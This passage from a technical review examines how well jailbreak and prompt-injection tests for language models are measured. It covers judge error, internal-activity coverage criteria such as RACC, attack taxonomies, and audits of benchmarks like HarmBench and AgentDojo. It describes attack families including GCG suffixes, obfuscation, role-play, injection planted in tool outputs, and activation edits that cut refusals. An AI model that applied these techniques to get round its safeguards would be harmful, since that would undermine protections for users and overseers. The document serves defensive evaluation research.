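so the direction is right for any judge that does better than chance. Suppose the true success rate falls from 20% to 10%. The pattern-matching judge would report a fall from 42% to 36%, which is much too high at both ends and understates the improvement but does show one.

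Large differences also remain when the judge changes. Under all eight judges tested by Wan and colleagues, the attack on internal activity had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the search for added characters. Results from a fixed protocol are therefore good evidence of a large change but much weaker evidence of a change of two or three points.

Chouldechova and colleagues object that repeating a procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. The same judge can have different error rates on a new version of a model, because the new version writes differently. If the version with the true rate of 10% explained its refusals at length and quoted the request, the judge's false-positive rate might rise from 0.3 to 0.4. The reported rate would then rise from 42% to 45%, although the true rate had halved. They cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of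 Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Developers can check for this by having people label a sample of responses from each version. They can also save the old responses so that a better judge can later score both versions. Neither precaution helps if the new version was trained on the test requests or their rewrites.

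## Controlled experiments on coverage of a model's internal activity

Testers can change most coverage figures by rewriting the list of items to be covered. A model's neurons could provide a fixed list, because their number is set and anyone with access to them can record which ones a test suite activates. Neuron coverage was a poor guide to faults in small image networks, but researchers have since tried it and several newer criteria on language models, in some cases with jailbreaks.

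### What researchers count inside a language model

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the text, and an MLP layer, which processes the result. A neuron here means one of the numbers that a layer outputs. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, has 32 blocks with thousands of neurons in each layer.

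Zhou and colleagues recorded these numbers at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its response. They measured neuron coverage, the share of neurons that pass a threshold on at least one prompt, and four other criteria:

- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one prompt. They set k to 10.
- The top-k pattern score notes which neurons are the k most active in every layer for a given prompt, and counts how many different combinations the test suite produces. They set k to 1.
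- TensorFuzz coverage treats a layer's output for one prompt as a point in space, groups nearby points into clusters and counts the clusters.
- Neural coverage, or NLC, measures how much the neurons in each layer vary across the test suite, both separately and together.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, write the last of these as

NLC = sum over layers of Σ |cov(a, b)|

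where the inner sum runs over all pairs of neurons a and b in a layer. The covariance cov(a, b) is the average, over all prompts, of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b).

Only neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage are fractions of a fixed total. Patterns and clusters are counts with no practical upper limit. NLC measures spread and can fall when a tester adds tests, so it isn't coverage in the usual sense. For example, if a neuron outputs 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, its variance is 25, and a third prompt with an output of 5 lowers the variance to 16.7. When Ren and colleagues added error-causing texts to their test suites, NLC fell every time.

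Zhou and colleagues left out several other criteria because they would have needed too much computation or storage. K-multisection neuron coverage, for example, counts how many sections of each neuron's output range the tests reach, and finding those ranges would require running the model on all of its training data. Storing the internal activity for 8,000 queries, which Zhou and colleagues estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. Criteria that compare each test with the training data have the same problem. Two others, which trace paths or causes from neuron to neuron, were designed for much smaller networks.

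Ren and colleagues computed some of these criteria on models of up to 7 billion parameters by using limited samples of text and, for the causal criterion, only three layers. The results therefore depend on which sample and which layers the tester picks. Even plain neuron coverage, which uses a fixed list of neurons, depends on the threshold the tester sets for counting a neuron as covered. On one set of texts, Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage of 97%, 60% and 37% for Llama 2 at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively.

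*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind SORRY-Bench) proposes nine coverage criteria specifically for language models. Four describe the output of the attention layers, three count active neurons across the whole response rather than at one token, and two measure how uncertain the model is about its next word. The paper tests them on false and toxic answers, not on refusals. One criterion, the share of neurons that pass a threshold at any point in the response, was already at 91% for Llama 2 7B when the test suite contained only one category of question, which leaves little room to tell a good suite from a poor one.

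### Adding paraphrases or attacks to ordinary queries

Zhou and colleagues ran their experiment on four open models: OPT-125M, Llama 2 7B Chat, Pythia 12B and Gemma 2 27B. Only Llama and Gemma had safety training. They started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 prompts of a single kind, either paraphrases of the ordinary queries, plain harmful requests, or attacks that put harmful requests into jailbreak templates. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that the answers stayed similar.

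They reasoned that under a good criterion, coverage should grow very little with paraphrases, which repeat what the suite already tests, and a lot with attacks. The criterion should also behave the same way across models. The table gives the average growth in the attention layers of the four models. The averages for plain harmful requests come from their results for each model.

| Criterion | 500 paraphrases added | 500 plain harmful requests added | 500 attacks added |
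|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

These are relative changes. For instance, adding the attacks raised neuron coverage in Llama 2 from 51% to about 61% of neurons.

NLC's average is misleading. It seems to separate the two groups best, but attacks more than doubled NLC in OPT-125M, a tiny model with no safety training, and raised it by only 5% in Llama 2. TensorFuzz coverage has the same weakness. It grew by 84% in OPT-125M, but in Llama 2 it grew almost as much with paraphrases (24.9%) as with attacks (25.3%). Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage, which were steadier across models. But neuron coverage was useful mainly in the attention layers, since attacks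 raised it by only 3% in the MLP layers.

The top-k pattern score grew by 33% whichever of the two groups the researchers added, and the raw counts explain why. In Llama 2's attention layers, the 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns. Adding 500 paraphrases produced 495 more, and adding 500 attacks produced 499 more. Almost every new prompt made a new pattern, so the score was just a count of the prompts, and 500 is a third of 1,500. (Plain harmful requests added only 370 patterns, probably because some of the 500 were repeats.)

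Zhou and colleagues had set k to 1 to prevent this, but a pattern combines the most active neuron from every layer. If each of the 32 attention layers had only two candidates for its most active neuron, there would still be 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns. A list that long has the same problem as a tester's grid of requests, operators and ordered pairs, where each test fills one new cell and the coverage figure doesn't show which cells matter. The score worked in Llama 2's MLP layers but failed again in Gemma's. In Llama 2's MLP layers, the 1,500 queries produced only 533 patterns, paraphrases added 113 and attacks added 483.

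### Whether the growth comes from the attacks

The experiment did not test a suite that added 500 more ordinary queries to the 1,500, so we can't tell how much of the 15.2% growth in neuron coverage would have come from any 500 new prompts on new topics. Studies of ordinary software had the same difficulty separating the effect of the number of tests from other effects.

Zhou and colleagues partly made up for this by also building suites in which the 500 prompts replaced ordinary queries, keeping the total at 1,500. Averaged over the four models, swapping in attacks raised neuron coverage by 10.7% and top-k neuron coverage by 5.6%, while swapping in paraphrases lowered them by 4.0% and 5.6%. So for these two criteria, attacks reach more neurons than the same number of ordinary queries. But TensorFuzz coverage fell slightly in Llama 2 and Gemma when attacks replaced ordinary queries.

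It is less clear why the attacks activate extra neurons. They raised neuron coverage by 24% in Pythia, which had no refusal training, and by less in both safety-trained models. This suggests that the effect doesn't come from getting past refusal training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful topics activate different areas of knowledge, and that attack prompts contain unusual templates and instructions. The second explanation fits the table better, because the plain harmful requests also have harmful topics but increased coverage much less. Testing harmless questions in the same jailbreak templates would help separate the two explanations, as harmless counterparts do in paired tests.

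The timing of the measurement supports the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues kept recording while the models wrote their responses, the difference between attacks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models. The criteria worked best before the model began its response. Zhou and colleagues also grouped the prompts by type, not by whether each attack had worked. The growth in coverage therefore shows that attack prompts produce different internal activity, but not that coverage can identify the attacks that succeed.

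Ren and colleagues ran the kind of control that is missing here, but on different tasks. They made small changes, such as misspellings, to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some changes did not affect the model's answer, while others made it wrong. In their example, the model had to say whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped it. They then added either the harmless changes or the error-causing ones to the original texts.

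Coverage rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. Criteria that count neurons going outside their usual range rose by 19 to 22 percentage points with harmless changes and by 20 to 23 points with error-causing ones. Across all the criteria, the errors accounted for only about 0.32% of extra coverage, and the rest of the growth came from the inputs being new. A tester could therefore easily mistake novelty for failure when coverage rises. The result may not fully carry over to jailbreak templates, which change a prompt far more than a misspelling does.

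In the same study, Ren and colleagues compared suites of varied texts with suites made by lightly altering a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the suites in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases, which makes internal coverage a fairly good measure of variety. Greater variety helps find refusal failures only if it is of a kind that affects refusal.

### Counting only directions related to safety

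Most of what a language model represents internally is unrelated to refusing harmful requests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) argue in *RACA* that counting every neuron therefore adds noise, and that a coverage criterion should count only safety-related activity. They later renamed their method RACC.

A tester who uses RACC begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful requests. The tester runs the model on each request and records the output of a middle layer, h(x), which is a list of thousands of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these outputs differ most from one another. RACC keeps the top 64. For any new prompt x, the activation of component j is

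f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where v_j is the direction of the component and μ is the average output over the calibration set. This number measures how far the prompt lies from the average harmful request along that direction. The tester also sorts the calibration requests into 32 clusters according to their activations.

RACC has six criteria, each calculated for layers 15 to 18 and then averaged. The table gives them with their default settings.

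| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | components with an activation above 5 on at least one prompt ÷ 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | components among the two strongest on at least one prompt ÷ 64 |
| Feature intensity coverage | (component, intensity range) combinations reached ÷ (64 × 10) |
| Semantic cluster coverage | clusters that are the nearest one to at least one prompt ÷ 32 |
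| Pairwise concept coverage | pairs of components both above 2.5 on the same prompt ÷ 2,016 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | clusters with at least one prompt nearest to them but more than 8 units away ÷ 32 |

The 2,016 is the number of pairs among 64 components, 64 × 63 ÷ 2.

Suppose a model has four components, and two prompts produce activations of (6, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 7, 4, 1). Component 1 exceeds 5 on the first prompt and component 2 exceeds 5 on the second, so safety feature coverage is 2 out of 4, or 50%. The two strongest components are 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 2 and 3 for the second, so top-k feature coverage is 75%. Of the six possible pairs, only (1, 2) and (2, 3) have both components above 2.5 on the same prompt, so pairwise coverage is 33%. Adding a paraphrase of the first prompt with activations of (5.8, 3.1, 1.2, 0) would change none of the three figures.

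Wei and colleagues intend coverage to stay nearly flat when a tester adds paraphrases or harmless prompts, to rise when the tester adds new harmful requests, and to rise most when the tester adds successful attacks. They tested whether it does on three models of about 7 billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5), with requests from SORRY-Bench and the harmful part of OR-Bench. All four kinds of addition had the same number of prompts, a control that Zhou and colleagues lacked. The table compares the average growth of the six RACC criteria with that of the five criteria Zhou and colleagues used.

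| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron criteria, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neuron criteria, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

The largest difference is for harmless prompts, which raised coverage on SORRY-Bench by 21.56% under the neuron criteria and by 0.76% under RACC. Someone who used the neuron criteria to judge a refusal test could improve its score more by adding ordinary questions than by adding attacks.

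The comparison is somewhat favorable to RACC because the average for the neuron criteria includes three weak ones. Zhou and colleagues had already found top-k patterns and TensorFuzz coverage inadequate, and plain neuron coverage started at 99% or 100%, so it could hardly grow. But top-k neuron coverage, one of the two criteria they recommended, also grew more with harmless prompts (28%) than with attacks (9%), so the main finding would hold with a fairer choice of criteria.

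A low score for harmless prompts is also a drawback when testing for over-refusal, which requires such prompts. RACC classes them as invalid inputs, so a suite that paired every harmful request with a harmless counterpart would get almost no credit for half its prompts.

### Results that break the predicted order

The evidence on attacks is much weaker. On SORRY-Bench, successful attacks raised RACC by 7.7%, and the same number of plain harmful requests raised it by 5.8%. For Vicuna the increases were nearly the same, at 7.63% and 7.62%. Four of the six criteria did not follow the predicted order in that model. Safety feature coverage, for instance, rose by 4.6% with attacks and 9.5% with plain requests. The fixed-size suites also had exceptions. Replacing some plain requests with successful attacks lowered Llama 2's cluster boundary coverage by 5%, while replacing them with paraphrases raised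 it by 5.5%.

Other tables in the paper give more reason for doubt than these few exceptions, which could be chance. Wei and colleagues checked whether the choice of settings matters by trying three values of each criterion's main setting on Vicuna, with both sets of requests. For the six criteria, this gives 36 comparisons between attacks and plain requests. They write that attacks consistently produced larger gains for the individual-component criteria. Across all six criteria, however, their figures show that attacks produced larger gains in four comparisons, equal gains in three and smaller gains in 29.

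The paper also reports four separate results for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench with the default settings. For each result, the table shows the average growth over the six criteria. The last row shows averages of the separate results for each criterion.

| Experiment | Attacks added | Plain requests added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.6% | 7.6% | 0.0 |
| Number of components | 7.9% | 7.7% | +0.3 |
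| Size of calibration set | 10.2% | 5.8% | +4.4 |
| Settings of each criterion | 4.5% | 7.5% | −3.0 |

The model, benchmark and settings are the same in all four, so the variation presumably comes from which prompts the researchers happened to draw. This variation is larger than the effect they were looking for. On this evidence, RACC reliably increases less for harmless prompts and usually increases less for paraphrases, but it doesn't reliably increase more for a successful attack than for one more plain request.

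Another experiment is more favourable. Wei and colleagues mixed successful attacks on SORRY-Bench requests with failed ones, which made up 70% of the pool, and used coverage to decide which batches to select first. Halfway through the pool, RACC had selected 110 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. RACC scored 0.66 and the neuron criteria 0.56, compared with about 0.5 for a random order. Since the pool consisted entirely of attacks, RACC can't have found the successful ones just by distinguishing attacks from other prompts. But each batch contained a single category of harm, so some of the gain may come from favouring categories in which more attacks succeed.

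That experiment also comes closest to how a developer would want to use coverage, which is to choose tests before knowing their results. In the main comparison, the researchers added only attacks they already knew had worked. A developer with such a collection has already found those failures, and a rise in the score from adding those attacks to the suite gives no information about undiscovered failures. The label "successful" also depends on a judge, and judges make errors.

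### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC replaces the tester's list of operators with 64 directions, but those directions depend on the choice of 100 calibration requests. In the main experiments, Wei and colleagues drew these requests from the same benchmark as the test suites, with equal numbers from each category. No request appeared in both, but the calibration set included every kind of harm in the suites.

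Wei and colleagues also tested RACC when the calibration set and the test suite covered different kinds of harm. Using the ten categories of harmful prompts in OR-Bench, they built calibration sets from two categories at a time and tested suites of 100 prompts. The average RACC score was 0.44 when the suite came from the same two categories, 10% lower when only one category matched, and 25% lower when neither did. They take this as a sign that RACC measures the specific concepts in its calibration set, which seems right. It also means that a suite of harms missing from the calibration set would score lower than one that repeats familiar harms, so relying on the score would discourage testers from trying new ones.

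When the calibration set does match, RACC scores rise with the number of harm categories a suite covers. In suites of 100 prompts, going from two categories to ten raised the average RACC score by 52%, while scores on the neuron criteria rose by 1%. A developer with a good set of categories could use RACC to notice when a large collection of unlabelled prompts covers only a few of those categories.

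The components seem to represent topics more than danger, because the analysis looks for how harmful requests differ from one another, and they differ mostly in subject. Wei and colleagues inspected five of the leading components and labelled them deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The prompts that activate a component most strongly needn't be harmful. Two of the leading prompts for the sexual content component ask for explanations of concepts, one of them sexual harassment. The prompt that added most to pairwise coverage asks how the assistant protects user data from hackers, which any model should answer. It activated 24 components together, covering 276 pairs, or 14% of the total.

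All of these experiments used small models, the newest of which date from 2024. The largest model Zhou and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and the largest Wei and colleagues tested, a larger version of Vicuna, had 13 billion. In that version, attacks raised RACC by more than plain requests did on SORRY-Bench (5.9% against 3.3%) and by almost the same amount on OR-Bench. Newer models are far more capable and developers train them differently, so nobody knows whether the same layers and settings would work on them.

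Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers see a model's responses but not its internal activity, so only the developers could calculate coverage scores based on that activity for Claude, GPT or Gemini. A customer or regulator would have to accept the developer's figure. The score would also describe only the model, not the full product with its added classifiers.

### When a paraphrase is redundant

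Zhou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both consider a coverage criterion better if paraphrases barely raise its score. Benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench include rewritten requests because a change of wording can turn a refusal into compliance. The two approaches contradict each other on whether a given paraphrase is a useful new test.

There is a strong case that paraphrases of ordinary questions are redundant as tests. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of France in two ways. A model that answers one correctly will almost certainly answer the other correctly, and they confirmed that their paraphrases drew similar answers. They then used coverage to filter out redundant tests, discarding any prompt that added less coverage than the average paraphrase. The filter removed between 73% and 92% of the paraphrases, depending on the model, and kept between 78% and 98%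 of the attacks.

Wei and colleagues extended the idea to harmful requests, using Vicuna to rephrase them. The assumption that paraphrases are redundant is much less safe for these requests. Vicuna's compliance with SORRY-Bench requests changed noticeably when they were phrased as questions instead of commands, yet paraphrases raised its RACC on the same benchmark by only 1.3%. Moshood and colleagues also included paraphrase and near-synonyms among their operators. A tester who filtered a suite like theirs for redundancy before running it might discard the prompts that would have exposed a failure.

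The two groups of researchers define "redundant" differently. One calls a paraphrase redundant if it asks for the same thing, the other if the model responds in the same way. For factual questions the two definitions nearly always agree, so the distinction hardly matters. But a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and answer it in another, and the tester can't know whether it will until the model has responded. A jailbreak template also leaves the underlying request unchanged, so the attacks in these experiments are themselves rewrites and would be redundant by the first definition. The researchers want the score to rise for attacks and stay flat for paraphrases, but many of the rewrites in SORRY-Bench, such as a switch to technical terms, fall between the two.

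Xie and colleagues take the opposite approach in *LeCov* and don't assume in advance that a synonym adds nothing. They use synonym replacement as one of five operators for creating new tests, and they keep a rewritten prompt for further changes if it produces new activity inside the model.

The way models represent harmful requests may explain how a criterion could miss these failures. If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reported, a paraphrase might weaken the refusal while barely changing how the model represents the topic and its harmfulness. RACC builds its components from differences among harmful requests, so it would probably register little change, even though the model's behaviour had changed completely.

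Researchers could test this with existing data for open models. They would collect pairs of paraphrases in which the model refuses one and answers the other, measure coverage with only the refused version in the suite, and then measure how much it rises when they add the answered version. For comparison, they would repeat this with pairs in which the model refuses both. If coverage rises no more for the first group than for the second, testers shouldn't use it to decide which rewrites to skip. They could still use it to choose a varied set of base requests, and then apply every operator to each of them.

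## Audits of attack taxonomies and public benchmarks

A model's neurons haven't so far provided a dependable list for measuring coverage, so testers mostly rely on human-made lists of attacks, usually taxonomies that sort known attacks into categories. An auditor can compare public benchmarks with a taxonomy and count the categories that at least one benchmark tests. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* and found coverage of at most 25% with one counting method and about 80% with another.

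### Four ways to sort attacks

Some taxonomies, such as SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, sort requests by the harm they ask for. These show which topics a test leaves out, but not which methods of attack. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) add in *Guarding the Guardrails* that harm categories work badly for attacks spread over a conversation. An attacker can approach a disallowed subject through several messages that each look harmless, making the harm explicit only near the end. A harm category captures little of the earlier messages that steer the model.

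Giarrusso and colleagues therefore sort attacks by technique. Their taxonomy has seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, and they match these to the names used in earlier work. Other papers call roughly the same family of role-play attacks "pretending", "virtualization" or "cognitive hacking". They refined the taxonomy using attacks by 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each spent two hours trying to mislead a small Italian and English model. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and 185 of their attacks succeeded.

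The researchers labelled each conversation with every technique it contained. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 because many conversations used techniques from more than one family. A single test can cover several families, and if it succeeds, the tester can't tell which technique was responsible. The students used techniques from all seven families, but impersonation appeared in 51% of conversations and privilege escalation (pretending to have special access) in only 7%. Success rates varied within families. One technique succeeded in 31% of the conversations that used it, compared with an average of 12% for its family.

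Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use seven categories of attack in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences that introduces an evaluation framework called Security Cube. They assign each attack to one category, according to its dominant mechanism. This makes counting simpler, but the categories overlap because some describe how the attacker finds a prompt, for instance by having another language model write it, while others describe what the prompt does or how many messages the attack takes. A persuasive conversation written by a language model could fit three of them. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on attack success rates alone, since two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and need different defences.

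Iyer and colleagues sort attack techniques by the defence each one gets around. They count an attack as obfuscation if a model that could decode every disguised text would stop it, and as persuasion if safety training that withstood social pressure would stop it. A developer who finds an empty category can therefore see which kind of defence the tests have not covered.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort attacks by how the attacker constructs the text. (Both papers carry the title *SoK*, short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security.) Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The text may come from the user or from something the model reads, such as a web page. Damianakis and Psounis asked what an attacker can change while the request stays the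 same, and arrived at six classes:

- the instruction itself
- the apparent source of the text
- its legibility
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it sets up
- the form it demands for the response.

They leave out jailbreaks that attack only a model's safety training, although many of those use the same constructions.

The choice of scheme determines what a given test covers. GCG, the automated search that adds a string of characters to a request, has a different place in each of these taxonomies:

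| Taxonomy | Sorted by | Place of GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | How the prompt steers the model | "Automatic attacks", outside the seven families |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | Attacks guided by the model's probabilities or internal signals |
| Iyer and colleagues | Target and defence bypassed | Safety bypass by obfuscation |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction of the text | Usually legibility, with the search method ignored |

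A tester who ran only GCG would cover none of the seven Sapienza families but one category in each of the other schemes.

### From 932 papers to 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract named attacks from 932 papers in a public database of research on language-model security, dated from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They excluded attacks that tamper with a model's training. This yielded 6,366 mentions from 863 of the papers. They then merged aliases and different spellings, which left 2,521 attack groups.

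The researchers designed a taxonomy with 507 leaves, the categories at the lowest level, and assigned the groups to them. Fewer than 5% of the groups matched a leaf by name, so Gemini placed the rest by meaning. (The researchers later dropped 161 groups that weren't attacks or were out of scope.) Each leaf also belongs to one cell of a matrix with four targets and six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a checklist of threats that software engineers use:

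- safety bypass, where the model writes harmful content
- tool hijacking, where it takes a harmful action, such as running code
- information theft
- service disruption, which makes the system slow, expensive or useless.

The paper appeared in May 2026, and a revision in June kept the main figures.

Reviewers checked 200 of Gemini's assignments and judged 184 (92%) correct. That rate depends on how strict the reviewer is. When two experts separately classified 115 attacks, one accepted Gemini's choice 92% of the time and the other 72%. Most of their disagreements arose because the stricter expert preferred a more specific leaf on the same branch.

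The two experts chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the 507 leaves, κ was 0.70, almost the same as the raw agreement rate, because people choosing among that many options rarely agree by chance. For the 24 cells, the experts agreed 86.1% of the time and κ was 0.84. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the 200 attacks again. It agreed with Gemini on the target for 94.5% of them, on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63.0%.

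A longer list describes each gap more precisely but makes two auditors less likely to agree on what a test covers. The benchmark audit partly avoids this problem because it reports cells rather than leaves, and because the researchers classified the benchmarks themselves by reading their documentation.

Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks in 13 papers that an expert read in full. All nine were lesser-known attacks, although the papers described them in as much detail as the famous ones it found. A method that tends to overlook unfamiliar attacks will make the literature look more concentrated than it is.

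None of the 932 papers in the collection mentions the attacks in 106 of the 507 leaves. The researchers added these attacks from other security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might do, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. The additions keep the taxonomy from just mirroring published research, but the collection contains no evidence on whether these attacks work.

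All four researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so has an interest in showing that public tests miss threats. The company's *New Frontier of GenAI Threats* (2025) had already promoted a company report on the "taxonomy, risks and solutions" of prompt attacks. However, the researchers released their taxonomy, records and code, so anyone can redo the count with different choices.

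### One attack under 29 names

The same collection shows how inconsistently researchers name attacks. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated method, appears under 11 names in 259 papers.

Duplicate names distort any coverage figure based on them. Suppose a tester collects 50 attack names from the literature without noticing that 29 of them refer to GCG. The list contains only 22 different attacks, so running GCG once covers 58% of the names but 5% of the attacks.

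Broad categories cause the opposite problem. Sixty of the leaves each hold ten or more distinct attacks, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. A test suite gets the same credit for that leaf whether it tries one of the 126 attacks or all of them. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting the leaf into four. Two unrelated benchmarks are both called RefusalBench, so matching by name alone can conflate different things as well as miss identical ones.

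### Why 25% and 80% are both correct

The main audit covers three benchmarks. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) test models that use tools, and in each case an attacker has planted instructions in the content a tool returns. The table shows the number of leaves in each cell. H, I and A mark the cells that HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test.

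| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

In Iyer and colleagues' mapping, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells, although the paper says that these two benchmarks and HarmBench have no overlapping cells. HarmBench shares no cell with either. Together the three cover 6 of 24 cells (25%). Two of the HarmBench cells are only partly covered, one with three methods and the other with two, and leaving them out lowers the figure to 4 of 24 (17%). Three other jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no cells.

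Both headline figures come from one formula with different weights:

coverage = total weight of tested cells ÷ total weight of all cells

If every cell has a weight of 1, coverage is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%, which is the share of combinations of target and technique that have at least one test. If a cell's weight is its number of leaves, coverage is 409 ÷ 507, or about 80%, which is the share of listed attack types that fall in a combination with at least one test.

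Iyer and colleagues prefer equal weights because leaf counts measure how much researchers have studied a threat, which may have little to do with its importance. This is a good reason to distrust the leaf-weighted figure of about 80%. But equal weights also imply a judgement about importance, since they give obfuscated requests for harmful content, with 125 leaves, the same weight as disrupting a service through images or sound, for which the taxonomy lists no attacks. A new benchmark for service disruption through instructions would raise the equal-weight figure from 25% to 29%, but the leaf-weighted figure only from 81% to 83%.

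The leaf-weighted figure of 80% overstates the share of known attack types that the benchmarks try. It counts all 364 leaves in HarmBench's four cells as covered, although HarmBench's 18 methods match at most 18 of them, or about 5%.

Only the top row of the matrix concerns refusing to produce harmful content. HarmBench tests four of that row's six cells (67%), which contain 97% of its leaves. The 25% figure therefore understates how widely public benchmarks test refusal. The row still has a serious gap under model internals. In one study in the collection, changing a small open model's internal activity reduced its refusal rate from 82% to 2%. This attack is available to anyone who downloads an open model, but not to ordinary users of commercial chatbots.

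The percentage also depends on the size of the cells. Splitting rows or columns doesn't always lower it, although Iyer and colleagues write that it can only do so. If an auditor split the safety bypass row into two kinds of harm and HarmBench tested both, the benchmarks would cover 10 of 30 cells, or 33%. The researchers are right that no regrouping of techniques would fill the service disruption row, because none of the six benchmarks tests anything in it, and this finding is more robust than any of the percentages.

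Benchmark makers can use the same freedom to their own advantage. *JailBound* (2026) reports 169 conditions for its own benchmark, selected from its own taxonomy, compared with 11 for HarmBench and 7 for AdvBench. The same comparison lists 18 attack types for HarmBench and 9 for JailBound, so HarmBench ranks above JailBound by that count.

### The same benchmarks on a different list

InjecAgent and AgentDojo have identical coverage in the Palo Alto Networks matrix because both use indirect injection to hijack tools or steal information. Damianakis and Psounis analysed how each benchmark's attack texts are constructed and found large differences.

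A language model labeled 8,663 attack templates and could assign each one to several classes. Its labels agreed closely with the first author's on a sample of 300, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques, where 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class. A class counts as covered if at least 5% of the templates use it.

| Templates | Instruction | Source | Legibility | Reason | Situation | Response form | Classes covered |
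|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 6 |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| 13 benchmarks together | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Attacks from a competition | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 | 5 of 6 |

AgentDojo covers four classes, twice as many as InjecAgent. Only three of AgentDojo's 36 templates fall in the fourth class, so with a threshold of 10% instead of 5%, it would cover three classes.

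The last two rows are more worrying for anyone who relies on such counts. The competition entries come from people who attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their attempts in response to its defences. By number of classes, the 13 benchmarks score higher than these attackers, with six against five. But only 5% of the benchmark templates disguise the text, while 69% of the attackers' templates do. A developer could cover all six classes with tests that contain very little of what attackers try against a defended system. (These are attempts rather than successes. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in this competition and one other achieved their goal.)

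Damianakis and Psounis suggest measuring red-teaming coverage by which attack classes a team has tried instead of by the number of prompts. The team would try each of the six classes, then vary the attacks within a class and combine it with classes that often accompany it. They call this "a design implication, not a demonstrated speed-up" and say it needs a controlled comparison with unguided variation. Their results also suggest that the six classes alone are too coarse a measure. They recommend that benchmarks report the share of tests in each class.

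### Thirteen datasets of requests for malicious code

Collections of test requests have problems similar to those of attack taxonomies. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public datasets that test whether models refuse to write malicious software. Each dataset contains between 100 and 12,662 prompts, and the datasets share no set of categories. One groups its prompts by three ways of exhausting a computer's resources, another by 13 kinds of malware, and some have no formal categories.

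Young and Moody merged these into a single list of 22 categories. The datasets contain little, compared with that list, about attacks on firmware, hardware, connected devices and software supply chains. A developer could test a model on several of these datasets and still know little about how it handles such requests.

The datasets' refusal rates aren't comparable either. In one dataset, models refused 29% of requests on average, and in another they refused 61% before any jailbreak. The two studies tested different models with different prompts and judges. None of the 13 datasets reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several labellers, for its refusal labels.

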